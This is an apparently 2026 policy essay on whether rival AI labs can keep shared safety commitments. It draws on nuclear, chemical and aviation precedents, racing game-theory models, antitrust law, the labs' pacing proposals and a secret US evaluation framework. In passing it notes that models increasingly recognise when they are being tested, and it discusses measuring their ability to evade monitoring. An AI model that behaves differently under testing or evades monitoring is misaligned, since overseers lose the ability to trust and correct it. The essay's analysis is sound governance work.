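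American reactors improved greatly over this period. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation (a little under ten months), and by 1990 it had about one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. These gains can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and later changes in electricity markets rewarded reliable plants. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

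After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO to supplement government oversight. But the commission saw that oil companies compete with each other, while nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and could show other utilities' engineers around their plants without losing business. This difficulty is even greater for AI labs, which might give away their best ideas by letting a rival's engineers in.

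### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to get similar results without penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to nearby residents. For years the association let companies assess their own progress and did not punish those that fell short.

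Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic releases, to which plants must report their emissions whether or not they belong to any programme. For each year from 1987 to 1996, they compared companies' emissions with the level expected for their size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

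Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members might have improved more slowly for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in a 2013 study of more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. One explanation is that the programme's good reputation protected members from pressure to clean up.

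In a companion paper, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%, a very different result from their finding on pollution. Both results cover the same programme over the same years, and the programme had no penalties for either accidents or pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms people downwind. A plausible reading is that voluntary codes help companies do things that already serve their interests, such as learning safer methods from one another, and do much less where safety mainly benefits people outside the company.

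AI labs face both kinds of danger. A lab loses a customer when its model deletes that customer's files, and a shared code would probably spread good ways to prevent this. The case for relying on promises is much weaker when a model helps someone make a pathogen, because the people harmed may never have used the model.

The chemical association changed Responsible Care in 2005, requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and to publish measures of their performance. The studies therefore describe the programme at its weakest, when it also most resembled the AI commitments of 2023.

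### Airlines and confidential reporting

American aviation combines voluntary cooperation with one of the strictest regulators in any industry. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal airline accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members study accident and flight data together, agree on which changes would prevent the most deaths and track whether airlines have made them.

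By the team's own figures, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft would have brought some of this improvement anyway. The FAA also made some of the remedies mandatory. In 2000, for instance, it required airliners to carry improved systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and gave airlines five years to install them. Airlines knew that a voluntary change might soon become compulsory, so they had less reason to hold out.

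Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their own airline, but there was no system for warning other companies. The FAA started a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

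NASA removes the names from aviation safety reports and publishes the lessons. In return for reporting within ten days, people avoid FAA penalties for accidental violations, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have submitted more than two million reports. The system is an example of coordination encouraging candour, and it depends on keeping the agency that receives reports separate from the one that punishes violations.

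A lab that reports an incident to the Super Intelligence Force is informing the same administration that took Fable 5 offline in an afternoon, and the October warning included no promise of leniency for prompt reports. Labs might report more near misses to a neutral recipient. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some warnings, but xAI and Nvidia do not belong to it.

Even aviation's system fails when nobody acts on the data it collects. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 occasions in the records from roughly the previous three years when planes and helicopters had come too close together near that airport, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

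### Checking the 2026 commitment against the record

Four features seem to explain most of the difference between these programmes: someone measures performance the same way everywhere, a company faces consequences for breaking its promises, one company's failure harms the whole industry, and a regulator can step in. Three industries are too few to prove that any single feature is essential, and all three had government regulation throughout.

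| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | Airlines | AI (Joint Commitment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measurement | Peer inspectors grade every plant | Members assessed themselves | Shared accident and flight data | Each auditor checks one company's own standards |
| Cost of breaking a promise | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | None | The FAA may make the change compulsory | None stated |
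| Shared reputation | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal | Strong | Growing since the break-ins of summer 2026 |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution law, but not the programme's codes | FAA can ground an airline | Export controls, with no link to the commitment |

Chemical companies shared a reputation after Bhopal, but that wasn't enough to make them all keep their safety promises. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want its competitors to behave, but it also lets a company benefit from the industry's good name while others do the work. Nuclear executives could not do this unnoticed because their peers saw their plants' grades. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and this could grow into a similar system if they adopted a single grading scale and let each other's chief executives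 see the results.

A lab's safety is harder to measure than a reactor's. Auditors can count a reactor's unexpected shutdowns, but they have no equally simple figure for whether a model is safe, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Still, many of the controls in the Joint Commitment are ordinary procedures that an auditor can check, such as whether the company tested the model before release, who could copy the weights, and how long a reported flaw stayed open. Auditors could also build on a framework for AI safety audits, mentioned by Deutscher, that the start-up AIUC published in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large businesses.

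The missing penalty would be fairly easy to add. An insurer could charge more to cover a lab with a poor audit, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, or the government could refuse to buy models from a company without a current audit. State laws and the European code already attach penalties to some related promises. Export controls give the Commerce Department a kind of reserve power, but Lutnick has never said that a company risks them by missing an audit. They would be far too harsh a penalty for a missed audit, so companies would have little reason to believe the threat.

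Hiring an auditor by 31 December is cheap and visible, and AI companies have usually kept promises of that kind. A more informative test will be how a company responds when its auditor finds a serious weakness shortly before a launch. Under the present terms, only the company's directors would be sure to hear of the weakness.

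## Can rival labs hold to a common safety standard?

A lab that finds a serious weakness just before a launch loses more by delaying if its rivals carry on. So whether labs keep to a common safety standard depends partly on what each expects the others to do. A race can push them all to take risks that none of them wants, and they have limited means of stopping this without a government's help.

### Why labs that prefer care may still rush

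An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If a disaster happens, each lab loses 50 and neither wins the prize.

- If both are careful, they expect equal shares of the prize and a 5% risk of disaster. Each expects 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 45.
- If only one goes fast, it expects 80% of the prize and the risk rises to 20%. It expects 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 50 = 54, while the careful lab expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6.
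- If both go fast, they expect equal shares again, but the risk is 35%. Each expects 0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 50 = 15.

| A lab's expected result | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 45 | 6 |
| Lab is fast | 54 | 15 |

A lab's expected payoff is 9 higher if it rushes, whatever its rival does, so both labs rush and expect 15 each, when they could have expected 45 each by being careful. Exchanging promises doesn't change this by itself, because a lab that trusts its rival to be careful still gains 9 by rushing.

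A penalty makes care the better option for a lab when the penalty for rushing, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds 9% of the prize. If inspectors catch one rushing lab in four, the penalty has to exceed 36% of the prize. For a prize of $100 billion, that would be $36 billion, while the highest fine in New York's RAISE Act is $3 million.

Evidence of danger can also change a lab's incentive to rush. Going fast raises a lab's expected winnings by 16.5 and the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, whatever the rival does. A lab that believes it would lose more than 110 in a disaster (16.5 divided by 0.15) will therefore be careful even if no one threatens it. For example, if both labs put the loss at 120, each expects 41.5 from being careful and 40 from rushing when its rival is careful.

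But both labs have to believe the evidence. If only one does, it slows down while the other still gains by rushing. The risk then falls only from 35% to 20%, and the cautious lab gives up most of the prize. Each lab also has to bear the cost itself, and bankruptcy may cap that cost below 110.

Labs can share evidence among themselves fairly easily, but they have no good way to fine one another, so penalties mostly have to come from a government, an insurer or a contract that a court will enforce. Labs that expect to deal with one another for years could also answer cheating with cheating, as in tit-for-tat. That works less well if rivals take months to notice it, or if whoever wins this round expects to win all the later ones.

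### When it is safer not to know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

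"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race between teams. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, sets whether the race is decided mostly by skill (high μ) or by cutting corners on safety (low μ).

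Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, s, slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises, unless μ is at least en, in which case every team chooses full safety.

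The table applies the formulas to a few cases. In all of them μ = 2, so a difference in skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

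In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks with safety. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Even so, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill. With two teams, low enmity (e = 0.5) and little room for differences in skill (μ = 0.5), the risk is 67% if teams know everyone's skill, 78% if they know only their own, and 50% if they know nobody's.

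Armstrong and colleagues' result is about sharing information on who is ahead, so it isn't an argument against labs sharing information in general. Every team in their model already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so the model can't show what happens when one lab teaches another about a danger it had underestimated. Together with the worked example, the result suggests that labs should share warnings freely and be more careful about revealing their progress. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a lab that warns its rivals about a new hacking ability also reveals that it has a model with that ability.

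The model is much simpler than a real race, with one winner, one round, equal enmity between all teams and no regulator. Real labs also can't go back to not knowing each other's capabilities, because they publish test scores with almost every launch. But they can reduce enmity or the number of competitors, and in the model either change lowers the risk in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing this through joint projects and agreed aims. They also thought that teams on better terms might agree to take more care than they would at the model's equilibrium.

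### Promises that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what an agreement on a common safety standard would need. In its model, pairs of developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. Cutting corners avoids the cost of safety measures and, in the main example, makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but the developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

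At that speed, the outcome depends on how likely a disaster is.

| Chance that cutting corners ends in disaster | What is best for the developers together | What they do if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Working safely | Mostly cut corners |
| Above 78% | Working safely | Work safely |

A regulator is needed only in the middle row. Punishing every developer that takes risks can help there, but it also deters developers in the top row from taking risks they would be right to take. Early in a technology's life, the regulator may not know which row applies.

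In a model by Han and colleagues, each pair of developers can promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. One that promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner, at some loss to the partner, or by an outside institution. This worked better than punishing all risk-taking. At low risk, developers who openly refused to promise came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle row, the most successful developers kept their promises and punished cheats. Some cheats survived when punishers lost a lot and did little damage.

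In the main version of the model, a developer that is willing to sign skips safety precautions whenever its rival refuses. The rival therefore gains no lead by refusing, which is part of why signing benefits a developer. Han and colleagues report similar safety results in a version where willing developers take precautions even if their rival refuses.

Han and colleagues' case against blanket rules depends heavily on what they count as a loss. In their model, a disaster takes away the risk-taker's gains and hurts nobody else, so a technology with a 30% chance of disaster can fall in the row where cutting corners is best. If the model counted harm to bystanders, that row would shrink, and for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, it would nearly disappear. The model also assumes that somebody always detects cheating. It covers races between two developers, though they expect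 larger races to behave similarly.

The finding about penalties is more useful. "Voluntary" in the paper's title means that developers are free not to sign, but those that sign are punished if they cheat. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is also optional but has no penalties for cheating, so the paper's results give no reason to expect it to work.

### What rival labs already share

The labs' most regular exchange is a private channel for warnings at the Frontier Model Forum, which also has an AI Safety Fund for independent research. Members mostly send evidence of danger, and sharing that kind of information is least worrying under the models. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about how the channel works, and outsiders can't tell whether a member ever holds back a warning that would embarrass it.

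In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. Anthropic's testers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's testers reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. A rival lab has the skill to find such faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to be fair, because the other lab will publish a report on its models too.

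Felstead mainly criticizes the labs for testing only public models. This protected their secrets, but customers were already using any model the tests found fault with. Testing before release would be more useful, but it would also reveal a lab's upcoming models to its rival. The joint announcement about cryptography in December 2026 suggests that the two companies can handle sensitive findings together when neither gains by acting alone. A limit on development is harder to maintain, because the first lab to break it may gain a great deal.

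### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

American competition law adds another difficulty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. Lawyers may still advise against it, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

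An agreement to pause is riskier because a lab that stops developing or releasing models restricts its output. Felstead assesses four versions of a plan for coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, without any agreement | Low |
| Labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test | High |
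| Each lab hires the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Labs are safest legally when they act entirely alone or entirely under orders. In the worked example, acting alone leaves the careful lab with 6.

Congress has already eased antitrust rules for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures that companies carry out under contract. If the companies notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act would probably cover two labs that designed tests together, but it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products, so a pause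 would fall outside it. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger, last a limited time and allow for review.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act faster by publishing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines protected many ventures whose members held 20% of a market or less, which would have been little use to the leading labs. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. But neither guidance nor a letter stops a private company from suing, and a new administration can take a different position.

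Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government convene companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions under an approved agreement. Officials must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials also call and chair the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, ventilators and medicines.

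That agreement was meant to increase production. Using section 708 to slow AI development would be new, and a court might doubt that it served national defence. Still, the section fits the problem fairly well, since officials who attend the meetings can see whether the companies are discussing dangers or prices. Using it would also make the pact depend on an administration that might later lose interest.

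In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower bill that would exempt AI labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Congress created a similar exemption for computer security in 2015. The bill would make it easier for labs to warn each other about threats, but it wouldn't help them agree to pause development.

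*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies in either a safety pact or a cartel can earn more by holding back together than by competing. But a cartel's extra profit comes from customers, while an honest safety pact's gain comes from avoiding disasters. An exemption could allow safety pacts without allowing cartels if it covered only named dangers, excluded prices and customers, and ended each pause when a lab passed a published safety test.

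### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On the same day, the heads of the two leading labs called for limits on the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it, mainly through Congress. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier.

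The speed limit is the most original of these proposals. Labs increasingly use AI models to build the next generation of models, and Amodei fears that models could eventually build their successors without people intervening in the process or understanding it. He suggests that after a lab develops a much more capable model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The lab could still sell the model during this period, but each generation would take longer to contribute to the next.

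Anthropic has begun to do some of this alone. It will experiment with a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

He hopes other labs will copy such steps, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. This gives labs a small reward for care without government involvement. In the worked example, the reward would have to be worth more than 9 to a lab, and recruitment alone is unlikely to achieve that when the prize is leadership of the industry.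 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic also races to superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages its rivals to race too.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on agreement among the labs. Their statement for OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence that would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

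OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It wants the first shared safety check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how a lab would pass.

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will struggle to pace AI at all, and struggle more to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Amodei's approach avoids much of that difficulty and the antitrust problem, because a statute would bind labs that disagreed, but it requires Congress to act. OpenAI's approach could start sooner, but it would be weakest when a lab that had agreed to a limit was about to be the first to reach it.

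### What should a limit measure?

Labs can hold one another to a limit only if they can tell who has crossed it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs adopt common limits and that no lab cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

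Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it misses what the model learns next, during reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A lab can also change the number by training or testing the model differently. And a cap on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

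oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures behind the reply. The last column is a capability index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Models with the same loss can have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o1 do. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each lab also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at different labs but not the loss values. Loss could still serve as one warning sign among several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed, but a lab that wanted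 to cheat could improve its models quickly while staying within the limit.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. The last may be the easiest to check, because computers log what they run. It would also suit the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would rather cap the computing power labs use for AI research than block models at particular levels of capability.

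When labs publish such figures, each lab learns how close its rivals are, which raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A limit can't work without this information, but sharing it helps only if labs keep to the limit. If labs disclose their progress and no agreement follows, they could race harder than before.

An outside evaluator can partly solve this problem, since it can see everything and report only what bears on safety. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal. Rivals therefore learned little they could copy,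 but they also had to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so that is a lot to ask of a competitor deciding whether to slow down. A pact would be more convincing if one evaluator had this access at every lab and judged them all by the same test.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has delayed one training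 run without stopping its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continues.

Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting periods. The middle column of the table shows the delay until AI can fully automate AI research, and the last column shows the delay until it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | AI research | White-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
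| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty on both sides, and they come from a model of events that have never happened. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in an AI model, however small. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the figures, because a repeated wait slows every generation of models, whereas a single delay happens once.

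The estimate of 2 to 3 days shows that a lab slowing down alone gives up far more time than the world gains. Anthropic gives up six weeks against its closest competitors, while the world gets at most a few extra days to prepare. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because its stated purpose was better security and alignment for one model, and six weeks of work on those could matter a good deal.

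### Developers outside the agreement

Any pact among American labs leaves out the Chinese developers who publish their models' weights. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The usual objection to such a pact is that careful labs would lose the lead to careless ones.

The worked example can test this with a few more invented numbers. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the two leading labs go fast, the total risk is 1 − 0.65 × 0.9, or 41.5%. If they keep a pact to be careful, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. Now suppose their caution lets the outsider catch up, and the outsider takes more chances because it might win, raising its risk to 30%. The total is then 33.5%. The pact now lowers the total risk by 8 percentage points instead of 27, and it becomes harmful only if the outsider's risk goes above about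 38%.

How well a safety pact among the leading labs works depends on whether those labs are the main source of danger. The first model to improve itself beyond human control, if there is one, will probably come from one of the most advanced labs, so a pact among them covers the right companies for as long as they stay ahead. Criminals who want a model for hacking, however, can wait a few months for an open one that nobody can withdraw. Against them, a pact gives defenders only those extra months, and open-source maintainers are already behind on fixing security flaws.

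Labs would lose their lead over outsiders if a safety pact bound them for too long, so they would want the right to leave when an outsider came close. That right would make them more willing to sign, but it would also make the pact easier to escape. A lab that wanted to race could exaggerate how close Chinese developers were, and its rivals would struggle to disprove it. It would be better for a government to decide when labs may leave, because it has intelligence about foreign developers and less to gain from the answer.

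Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether the American lead over China is long enough to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and would protect the lead with export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the United States has. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

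Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. A pact among American labs might be enough if the research takes a few months, but if it takes years, the pact can only be a first step towards one that includes China. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called in September for the United States to lead work on international standards, with common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. No authority over both Washington and Beijing could fine either of them for rushing, but they can still show each other evidence of danger. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

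## Does a close and secret relationship weaken oversight?

Officials who decide whether a model is safe to release often rely on evidence that the public can't see. Under the voluntary framework created by Executive Order 14409, Americans have to trust those officials even more, because the framework's rules are secret too. Some of the secrecy is justified, but it covers so much that outsiders can hardly tell whether the government is overseeing the AI companies, favouring some of them or deferring to them.

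### How the framework stayed secret

At the start of July, US officials were negotiating with AI companies over the release of new models. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

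The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies met officials in Washington to go through the document. The sources for *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described it as a draft, so it is unclear how final it was. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology.

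Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration that week to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that they wanted a reply within 30 days and a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" that Congress would help write. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

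On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds. It sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without any outside check, which companies could release models and which customers could have them.

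The government's first response was 132 pages, almost entirely blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

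On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused despite an agreement they had reached with Protect Democracy in September. They cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, companies' commercial secrets, and the privacy of presidential, legal and internal advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

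Some of these claims are stronger than others. A lab's list of customers is an ordinary commercial secret. But officials withheld the framework's text partly as internal advice, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the protection for an agency's deliberations does not cover its final policies. That precedent may not help Protect Democracy much, because a valid national security claim would be enough to keep the text secret.

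### What outsiders have learned about it

To justify withholding the records, the government had to describe each one in an index, and the descriptions reveal a good deal about the scheme. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one Commerce Department letter that told AI labs which trusted partners were cleared to use a model before its release. Officials traced the scheme's legal authority to a draft executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version.

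Officials began clearing partners the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, five weeks before they had a framework, and were still doing so seven weeks after they finished it. In July a White House official had insisted that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The officials' own index shows that they help decide who gets a model early, even if they may not formally approve public launches.

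Most of what is publicly known about the text comes from anonymous sources, many of them in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

| Matter | What outsiders know | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks; neither term has a clear definition | Anonymous sources |
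| Subject of the tests | Hacking ability | The June order and press reports |
| Length of government access | Up to 30 days | The June order and anonymous sources |
| Stage of development | As close to launch as possible | Anonymous sources |
| Reviewers | Officials from several bodies | Anonymous sources |
| Early access for partners | Officials clear the partners, whose names are secret | The government's index |
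| Response to an alarming result | Unknown | |
| Deadline for a decision, or right of appeal | Unknown | |
| Companies taking part and number of reviews | Unknown | |

Testing a model shortly before launch lets officials examine the safeguards that customers will get. But a serious flaw is harder to fix at that stage, and the lab has more reason to argue about it. Late testing also misses whatever the lab's own staff did with the model in the preceding months.

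Nolan points to an Axios report of a rule that would address part of this problem. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the lab's employees would have only limited access. Without it, a lab could use a powerful new model to speed up its research while officials were still testing the model. The rule may be the framework's most demanding, but outsiders can't check whether it is in the final text or whether any lab has followed it.

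The framework apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights, including the leading Chinese ones. Some American developers of such models can't tell whether they could submit one voluntarily.

### Who the government's testers answer to

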